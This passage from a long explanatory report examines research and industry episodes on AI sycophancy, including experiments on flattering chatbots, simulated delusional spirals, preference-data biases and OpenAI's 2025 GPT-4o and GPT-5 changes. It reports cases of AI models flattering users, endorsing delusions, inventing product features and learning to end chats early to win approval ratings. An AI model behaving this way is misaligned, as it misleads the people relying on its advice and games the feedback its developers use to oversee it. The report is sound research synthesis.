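Across the 30 tasks, the default-style chatbot narrowed the gap between people's choices by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. One standard deviation is the typical spread of people's choices in a task. Choices moved closer together in 25 tasks, but the evidence for this was at least borderline in only ten of them. There was similarly strong evidence that choices moved apart in only one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee.

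| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Default-style chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways** | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| **Average error on tasks with a right answer** | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| **Certainty about one's decision on other tasks** | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| **Gap between the two groups' confidence about which side is right** | −0.07 | +0.12 |

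Convergence does not by itself show that people's decisions improved. A generous person who sends less after a chat has not corrected a mistake, and two people who follow the same chatbot uncritically will also converge. In the seven tasks that had a right answer, however, the default-style chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. That figure combines the effects of accepting good and bad advice, so it does not measure how often people overrelied on the chatbot. It does suggest that people were better off with a mildly sycophantic adviser than with none.

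Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey raised the subject of sycophancy just before asking for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

However, the extra flattery in the agreeable version cancelled most of the convergence. The remaining 0.03 standard deviations could be chance, but choices did not move apart. The effect on accuracy is unclear. Error fell by 0.10, or by 0.04 after adjustment for differences between tasks and people, and neither reduction is clearly different from the default-style chatbot's.

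The agreeable version did make people more confident that the best decision was on the side they had first leaned towards, much as people in the rearrest experiment became more confident when an algorithm agreed with them.

Arguments seemed to matter more than tone, since the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than how flattering the chatbot was. Extra supporting points also didn't appear to make people more receptive to opposing ones, which counts against the idea that an assistant must flatter people before they will listen to criticism. These are correlations within conversations, which makes them weaker evidence than the comparison between chatbots.

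### What companies supply

To see whether the experiment's models were typical, the researchers sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. The share of considerations supporting the user has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, which is indistinguishable from no change. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default-style chatbot. All of them were less sycophantic than the agreeable version, although any of these companies could probably make a model much more flattering by adding a sentence to its system prompt.

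First replies may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in long conversations, but there is a little evidence about long conversations too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, in which one model plays a user with, for example, manic or conspiratorial ideas and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test and pushed back more. Both models come from the same company, but this result also gives no sign that competition is making chatbots more flattering.

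All 102 models, from 17 companies, raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, so by this measure no company offered a neutral model. This fits Cheng and colleagues' view that the market is unlikely to correct sycophancy on its own. But the flat trend in sycophancy counts against the stronger claim that competition keeps making assistants more sycophantic.

The trend also counts each model once, however many people use it. If many users had switched from the least flattering models to the most flattering, the average user would have encountered more sycophancy even if the average across models stayed the same.

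### What users choose

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later conversation. They knew this choice would take effect for one participant in a hundred, which makes it somewhat stronger evidence than simply asking whether they would return. The researchers did not tell them how the chatbots differed.

On five-point scales, people rated the agreeable version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default-style one. They also chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often, where the overall rate of repeat choice was 65%. The evidence for that last difference is borderline, and all three differences are tiny. Flattery clearly didn't attract people, but these results are too weak to conclude that it drives them away. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the rate of repeat choice by more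 than five percentage points, so a company that wants users to return would gain more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

The averages could still understate the harm if people seek advice mainly on the decisions where flattery sways them most. To test this, the researchers asked participants before each decision whether they would rather discuss that decision or a later one with the AI. The default-style chatbot made choices converge by 0.20 standard deviations whether or not participants had wanted to discuss the decision. Participants were most interested in using AI for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less interested in using it for moral ones.

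Participants had unusual reasons to value usefulness over comfort. In most of the tasks, real money depended on their decisions. They also had little attachment to their leanings, which they had stated a moment earlier by pressing a button, and in about 86% of chats they sent the researchers' prewritten opening message unchanged. The user with the meal-kit plan, by contrast, would have spent months hoping it would succeed and would already have a launch date.

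### Whether users allow for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to lean their way and correct for it, much as a reader of job references discounts the praise. In their mathematical model, two users start with different estimates, separated by a gap G. The chatbot has its own honest estimate, but shifts what it reports by an amount β towards each user's leaning. Each user subtracts the shift they expect, b, and then moves a fraction w of the way from their own estimate to the corrected one. The gap between the users changes by

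w × [2(β − b) − G]

One of the experiment's tasks was to forecast a company's earnings, and the right answer was $84,000. Suppose one user guesses $100,000 and another $76,000, and the chatbot knows the answer but shifts it by $4,000, reporting $88,000 to the first and $80,000 to the second. Users who expect exactly that shift both recover $84,000. If each then moves halfway towards it, they end up at $92,000 and $80,000, and the gap has halved from $24,000 to $12,000. Users who expected no shift would end up at $94,000 and $78,000, which is still closer than they began. (The guesses and shifts are invented.)

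In this model, flattery widens the gap between people's choices only when it exceeds what they expect by more than half the original gap, or $12,000 in the example. This would explain why a chatbot as sycophantic as familiar products narrowed the gap, while an unexpectedly sycophantic one barely changed it.

The paper's evidence that people learn to make this correction is that the default-style chatbot produced more convergence among people who use AI at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among those who use it less (0.10). But frequent users may instead give the advice more weight (a larger w), and they did rate the chats as more useful.

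The agreeable version helps distinguish these explanations. If frequent users were better at correcting for flattery, the formula implies that they would also have converged more than others with the agreeable version, and by the same margin. If they merely gave advice more weight, the difference would have almost disappeared, because the term in brackets was close to zero for that version. Both groups converged by about 0.03. The estimates are noisy, but they fit the second explanation better, so experience may have made people more willing to follow a chatbot without making them better at correcting for its flattery.

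A more direct test is to tell people about the flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less, considered it less objective and were less willing to return to it (d = −0.15). But they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect on those judgements, but if people were correcting for flattery, the warning should have made them less swayed by it.

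Such a banner would be bad for a company because it would reduce users' intention to return without clearly improving their judgement. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. If so, people may be unable to correct for sympathy even if they can correct for a slanted earnings forecast.

### A perfect reasoner who knows about the flattery

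Even flawless reasoning may not protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who draws the right conclusion from whatever evidence they believe they have. The user starts undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

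In each round the user voices an opinion, and the more strongly they believe an answer, the more likely they are to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced. In one version of the simulation, the sycophantic chatbot can also make evidence up.

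A sycophantic chatbot can mislead this user even if it reports only true facts. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user has just expressed a doubt. The chance that at least one of the two facts supports the doubt is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The chatbot can therefore usually report a true fact that supports the doubt, which makes the user more likely to express doubt again. If the user believes the chatbot is impartial, each such fact multiplies the odds they give to the false answer by 1.5. An undecided user becomes 99% sure of the false answer after seeing twelve more facts for it than for the true one.

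Chandra and colleagues call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral, and they ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy to measure its frequency. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but with one that always flattered and could invent evidence, it happened to half of the users who were unaware of the flattery.

They then simulated a user who knew how the chatbot chose its replies but had to work out how often it flattered. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts was harder to detect, and it caused extra spirals at these higher levels too. Rules that only forbid false statements would therefore leave part of the problem in place.

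These simulations conflict less with the economists' account than they seem to. On average, Chandra and colleagues' informed users learned how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its evidence accordingly. The spirals happened to a minority who saw a run of misleading evidence. An experiment that measures average choices could find convergence even if a few people were becoming dangerously certain of something false.

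The two models also describe different kinds of conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's user receives one slanted message, while Chandra and colleagues' user receives a hundred, each influenced by the opinion the user has just expressed. The chats in the economists' experiment averaged nine messages, half of them from the user, which left little time for a spiral to develop. Real spirals may be worse than simulated ones in one respect. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users raised. Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows that knowing about flattery is not a complete defence. But it involved no real people, and its rates depend on settings the researchers chose, so they can't be used to estimate how many people come to harm.

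A short chat can also mislead people when the chatbot is their only source of evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. People guessed, saw another sequence from a chatbot and guessed again.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule |
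|---|---|
| **Random even numbers, whatever the guess** | 29.5% |
| **Sequences that contradicted the guess** | 14.1% |
| **Sequences that fitted the guess** | 8.4% |
| **GPT-5.1's default behaviour** | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Contradicting the guess, the closest condition to candid disagreement, worked better than the default (p = 0.043), but unselected evidence worked best. In the economists' tasks, by contrast, participants already had the relevant facts, and the chatbot could help with arithmetic or mention an argument they had overlooked. An assistant's slant probably does less damage when people can compare its reply with other information.

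In the number game, unflattering evidence may also have made people more likely to leave, which a company would not want. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences left before giving their final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. The reasons are unknown, and the task took only about five minutes.

### No chatbot more candid than the default

Every chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment sided with the user at least as much as the default-style one did. The results therefore show that people do not want more flattery, but the experiment did not test whether they would accept less. The researchers suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy at about the level users like best. If so, a more candid assistant would lose approval too, as the one Naveed and Fain tested did.

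How large that loss is matters more than whether it exists. If approval peaks near the default and declines gradually on either side, a small step towards candour would reduce it very little. The agreeable version raised the share of supporting considerations by 15 points and lowered repeat choice by 1.5 points. An equal step in the other direction would bring the share to about 47%, which is roughly even-handed. If that step also lowered repeat choice by 1.5 points, few companies would notice. But Naveed and Fain found that satisfaction dropped by more than half a point, which suggests that approval falls faster on the candid side, at least when the candid assistant is also blunt.

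Such a step might also help users. The same 15 points of extra support reduced convergence by about 0.18 standard deviations. If that relationship continued below the default, a chatbot that raised an equal number of considerations on each side would make choices converge by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is an extrapolation, and more convergence would help only where it brought people closer to a good decision.

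It is also doubtful that the results extend to more personal matters. In the eight tasks with a moral or social side, the default-style chatbot made choices converge by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The difference between these tasks and the others could also be due to chance. Even these tasks mostly concerned strangers and small sums. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity, and their experiment included no personal decisions such as whether to apologise to a sister.

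## What user ratings reward in real conversations

Most of the people in these experiments used an assistant because researchers asked them to. Companies can also learn from people who bring their own questions and rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or vote for the better of two answers. Developers call these ratings and votes *preference data* when they use them to train or rank models. OpenAI used thumbs-up data this way in 2025.

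### Which answers raters chose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias toward agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset, where crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choice. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

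The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively for the misconception, with two corrections, one bare and one that explained the mistake. Claude 2 was trained using a preference model, a program that predicts which reply raters would favour. This model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. An assistant that objects without giving reasons would therefore do badly under this kind of training.

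Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the sycophantic reply instead, it had probably misled them rather than flattered them, because they didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves. They couldn't look anything up, and the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

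Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the question again in 2026 with three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used, and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the more agreeable reply was preferred, minus how often the less agreeable one was.

| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | Chatbot Arena (visitors with their own questions) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
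|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| **Valid factual claims** | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| **Contested moral or interpersonal claims** | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| **Invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for the more agreeable reply was reasonable, because the user was right. The worrying figure is the 23.4% for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the only set in which people judged answers to their own questions. Crowdworkers playing a user have no personal dispute to defend. The figure may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons and this one could rest on little more than that. But it fits the experiments on personal conflicts, where people also preferred an assistant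 that took their side.

Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were the two datasets with the stronger preference for agreement. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap in favor of agreement grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. A company that hires raters to stand in for its users may therefore misjudge what those users will reward.

### How a cheerful tone affects a leaderboard

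Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two models and choose the better answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 study by the site's operator, LMArena, tested whether tone affected the votes. It used one of Google's models to classify replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

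Those win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful models may also be better or write longer answers. The operators therefore controlled for each model's strength and for the length and formatting of its replies. A very positive tone still helped, with a coefficient of 0.029. Without the controls for length and formatting, the coefficient was 0.042, so about a third of the apparent advantage came from cheerful replies being longer or more heavily formatted. Emojis made almost no difference.

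xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. These changes reflect length and formatting as well as tone, but they still show that a developer could climb the unadjusted ranking partly through style, without giving better answers.

A positive tone is different from agreement, but the classifier could not fully separate them. In the post's example of a very negative reply, the user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot correctly says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. People may therefore have voted against some negative replies because they corrected the user, and against others because they contained mistakes. In the post's example of a reply classed as negative but not very negative, the chatbot scolds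 the user for a redundant phrase and then gets a simple puzzle wrong.

Very negative replies also beat neutral ones in 54% of contests. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that these were often replies to people who had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. If so, people will reward harshness when they have asked for it, but that is little evidence of how they would react to an objection they had not asked for.

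### Approval before and after acting on advice

People usually vote between two answers before they have used either. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of what happened later in the same conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or hand Claude a personal action such as writing a message to a partner.

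Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

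This is weaker evidence that approval turns to regret than it appears. The classifier often identified harmful actions by users' expressed regret, so low ratings in that group were almost guaranteed. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would not have been counted. The result for false beliefs has the opposite problem, because the signs of a new belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up. The study shows that some people come to regret following Claude's advice, but it doesn't measure what share of those who first approved of the advice came to regret following it.

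The study also did not compare agreeable replies with candid ones. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, but a chatbot that firmly told users they had behaved badly could also be classed as replacing their moral judgement. And people may like a ready-made message simply because it saves them work.

A company can collect these ratings without building their bias into its models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more replies strengthens the selection for whatever the preference model rewards, but it did not change the share of risky replies much. The preference model therefore did not strongly favour risky replies, as users seem to, or strongly penalise them.

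### What happens when users push back

Users can also show displeasure by arguing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user (about 639,000), and found 37,657 requests for guidance. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but relationships came up so much more often than spirituality that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

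Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because the grader counted giving way when challenged as one form of sycophancy, and Claude can only do that if someone challenges it.

Anthropic suggests that sycophancy is more common in relationship conversations partly because users push back more often there (21% of users, compared with 15% elsewhere). Pushback seems to explain only a small part of the difference. If it raises the sycophancy rate by nine percentage points, the six-point difference in pushback would add only about half a point, yet the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points above the average. Pushback may be more persuasive in these conversations, or Claude may be agreeing from the start because it has heard only one side.

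Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles, so the grades did not depend on users' approval. The researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. Other changes to the model may have contributed.

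The post gives no figures for how users rated the less sycophantic model or whether they kept using it.

### From a thumbs-up to a second visit

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links ratings to whether new users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, later returned. A thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 5% higher odds of using the chatbot again between the eighth and fourteenth days after it. The same increase in thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds, and in heart reactions with 8% higher odds. These differences are small. If 40% of new users would normally return, 5% higher odds would mean about 41%. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to rate it well and to return.

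*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also found a weak correlation (0.15) between the sentiment of developers' messages to a coding assistant and whether they came back. Sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in return. Developers who returned were mostly neutral, while those who left were more often negative, so avoiding frustration may have mattered more for these users than delighting them.

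Ratings are a poor guide to churn partly because so few people give them. Users of Meta AI put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. According to Anthropic, people are more likely to rate conversations that are especially good or bad, so ratings over-represent both. The meal-kit user might press thumbs-down at the first objection, and the company would record a complaint. But if the user closed the chat without rating it and redid the sums, the company would have no record that the objection had worked.

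Han and colleagues also tested the effect of training on this rare signal. They trained two versions of a chatbot partly to get hearts, giving hearts more weight in one version, and compared them with a third trained only for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts. The version that gave hearts more weight received 28% more of them than the third version, but it was also bubblier and scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

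That version also learned to end conversations too early, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers report no effect on whether users return. The correlation they found earlier gives little reason to expect a large effect. If it applies to hearts per reply, the gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 replies would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of returning.

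A company could instead measure engagement directly, but long conversations are not necessarily good ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user.

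Asking for ratings later might help, because people would then know how the advice had turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using small models that advised simulated shoppers. Each shopper wanted a particular feature, and only the model could see which products had it. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product with the feature scored above 0, with higher scores for cheaper products.

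When the chatbot learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the purchase score fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose. These raters were language models, but in a follow-up study with real people, the chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulation also produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

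Bad advice is often harder to recognise than a missing feature on a television. A user who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the chatbot was wrong about the friend. The people in Anthropic's data who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so they might have given the conversation another thumbs-up if asked to rate it again later.

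## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: an agreeable model withdrawn and a cooler one resisted

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In August it launched a much less sycophantic model, and so many users objected that it brought back the model it had replaced for paying customers. It is hard to draw conclusions about churn from these episodes because OpenAI changed many things at once and has published very little about who left. They should otherwise be better evidence than any experiment, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT in those months without being paid to stay.

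### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

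Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report a simpler diagnosis by OpenAI's teams, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get a new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Experiments on sycophancy almost never measure whether ordinary users return, as this test did. The size of the increase is not public, and HH also differed from its predecessor in memory and training data, so flattery may account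 for only part of the increase.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. However, three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it released HH because the users in the trial liked it.

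Complaints began immediately. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after completing the rollout, and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

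The trial and the public reaction don't necessarily contradict each other, because a trial measures the average user's response, and a version that mildly pleases most people can still infuriate a vocal few. Publicity may have mattered too. People value a compliment less after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT giving the same one to a cereal café. A small trial would miss this effect because its participants don't see one another's chats.

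The episode is poor evidence that sycophancy drives users away. HH was the default for only a few days, OpenAI has not said how many users left, and the one measure of return that employees described suggested that users were more likely to come back with HH. OpenAI withdrew the update because of public ridicule and its own judgement.

OpenAI also withdrew less sycophancy than it seemed to. It described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, an update from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it.

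In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term use would be a risky measure of satisfaction. When OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may just use ChatGPT more, but a company that measured satisfaction by daily use would still count them among its most satisfied users.

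The Times also identified almost 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. In several cases, ChatGPT had endorsed a delusion. It told a recruiter in Toronto, for example, that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases cannot establish how often ChatGPT causes such crises.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

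OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and had trained it partly on a score for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out a bad reply, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. A model trained on one sycophancy score will tend to do well on similar ones, so the early A/B tests in real conversations are more convincing. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

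OpenAI therefore had two groups of ordinary users, one with a much less sycophantic assistant than the other, and could have compared how many in each group came back, but it has not published that comparison. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI concedes only that reducing sycophancy can at times reduce user satisfaction.

GPT-5 also made fewer mistakes. On typical ChatGPT questions, 44% fewer of the standard model's replies contained a major factual error. If users still accepted the same share of wrong answers, they would have acted on far fewer of them without getting better at checking. Nobody has reported whether that share changed, so neither this launch nor the April update is direct evidence about overreliance.

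The new model replaced the old ones for ChatGPT users without notice. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that there was "no deprecation period at all". Complaints soon filled the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a model they built their work around and others who felt bereft. One of the bereft users wrote a post, which received 10,000 upvotes, saying that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and declaring, "I'm done".

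Many complaints about GPT-5 were unrelated to how much it agreed with users. TechCentral.ie reports that users found it slower, its answers shorter and its limits on prompts tighter, even for subscribers. In The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), Altman explains that a fault in the program that automatically chose between GPT-5's versions had made it perform significantly worse at times. These problems would have annoyed people even if GPT-5 had been as sycophantic as the model it replaced.

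OpenAI reversed course within days. Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and OpenAI had also raised usage limits. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

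*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) mentions cancellations in its headline, but there is no public count of how many people left. Altman told The Verge, in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, that ChatGPT was "hitting a new high of users every day". He had a strong incentive to say so, and newcomers attracted by a widely publicized launch could have hidden the departures. Still, a mass exodus would be hard to reconcile with record use.

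The complaints probably overstated how many people preferred the old model. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, had evaluators compare the two in conversation. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time, with the rest tied. Surge AI called GPT-4o "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 "a polite professional". Unlike the people who complained, these evaluators had not just lost a model they were attached to. If their nearly even split is typical, much of the anger in August came from suddenly losing a familiar model, and less from a general dislike of the new style.

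According to Futurism, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also thought the Reddit comments showed how polarised users were. An average satisfaction score would not show this, because if half of users like a change and half dislike it equally, the average barely moves. The company may still lose some of the users who dislike it.

### A warmer tone and a choice of personalities

The week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* says the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests had found no increase in flattery. In effect, the company was trying an assistant that is warm but still disagrees, a combination missing from Naveed and Fain's study. OpenAI has not published how the change affected users' ratings or whether they came back.

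A sycophancy test also does not measure one of the risks of warmth. People were more likely to follow wrong answers from Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot, even though they had given it no opinion to agree with. GPT-5's new phrases are milder than that chatbot's, but they could increase overreliance without making the model more sycophantic.

Some users disliked the change. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone about to launch a product built on GPT-5 complained that its responses now included "Great question!"

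OpenAI also responded by letting users choose ChatGPT's personality. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), all of which met the company's internal standard for sycophancy. By autumn the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Presets could solve the problem of bluntness if they changed only the assistant's manner. The meal-kit user could choose the gentle Listener and still learn that the business loses $36 on each customer. Presets would be less useful if they also changed how often the assistant objected, because the people who most need correction may be the least likely to ask for it. In an earlier experiment, between a fifth and a quarter of people chose the candid assistant after trying it alongside an agreeable and a neutral one. Fewer would presumably look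 for it in a settings menu, so most people's experience would still depend on the default.

By October OpenAI was worried about growth. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

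This is the best evidence that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced its use, but it is one executive's diagnosis, made while competitors were improving. It also shows why small effects matter to a company. If a cooler style lowered daily use by 2%, a drop too small for most of the experiments to detect, it would cancel about two-fifths of the growth OpenAI was aiming for.

Other changes in the same months may have made up for that. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models in October and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

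### The last users of GPT-4o

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced the decision two weeks earlier, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2, released in December.

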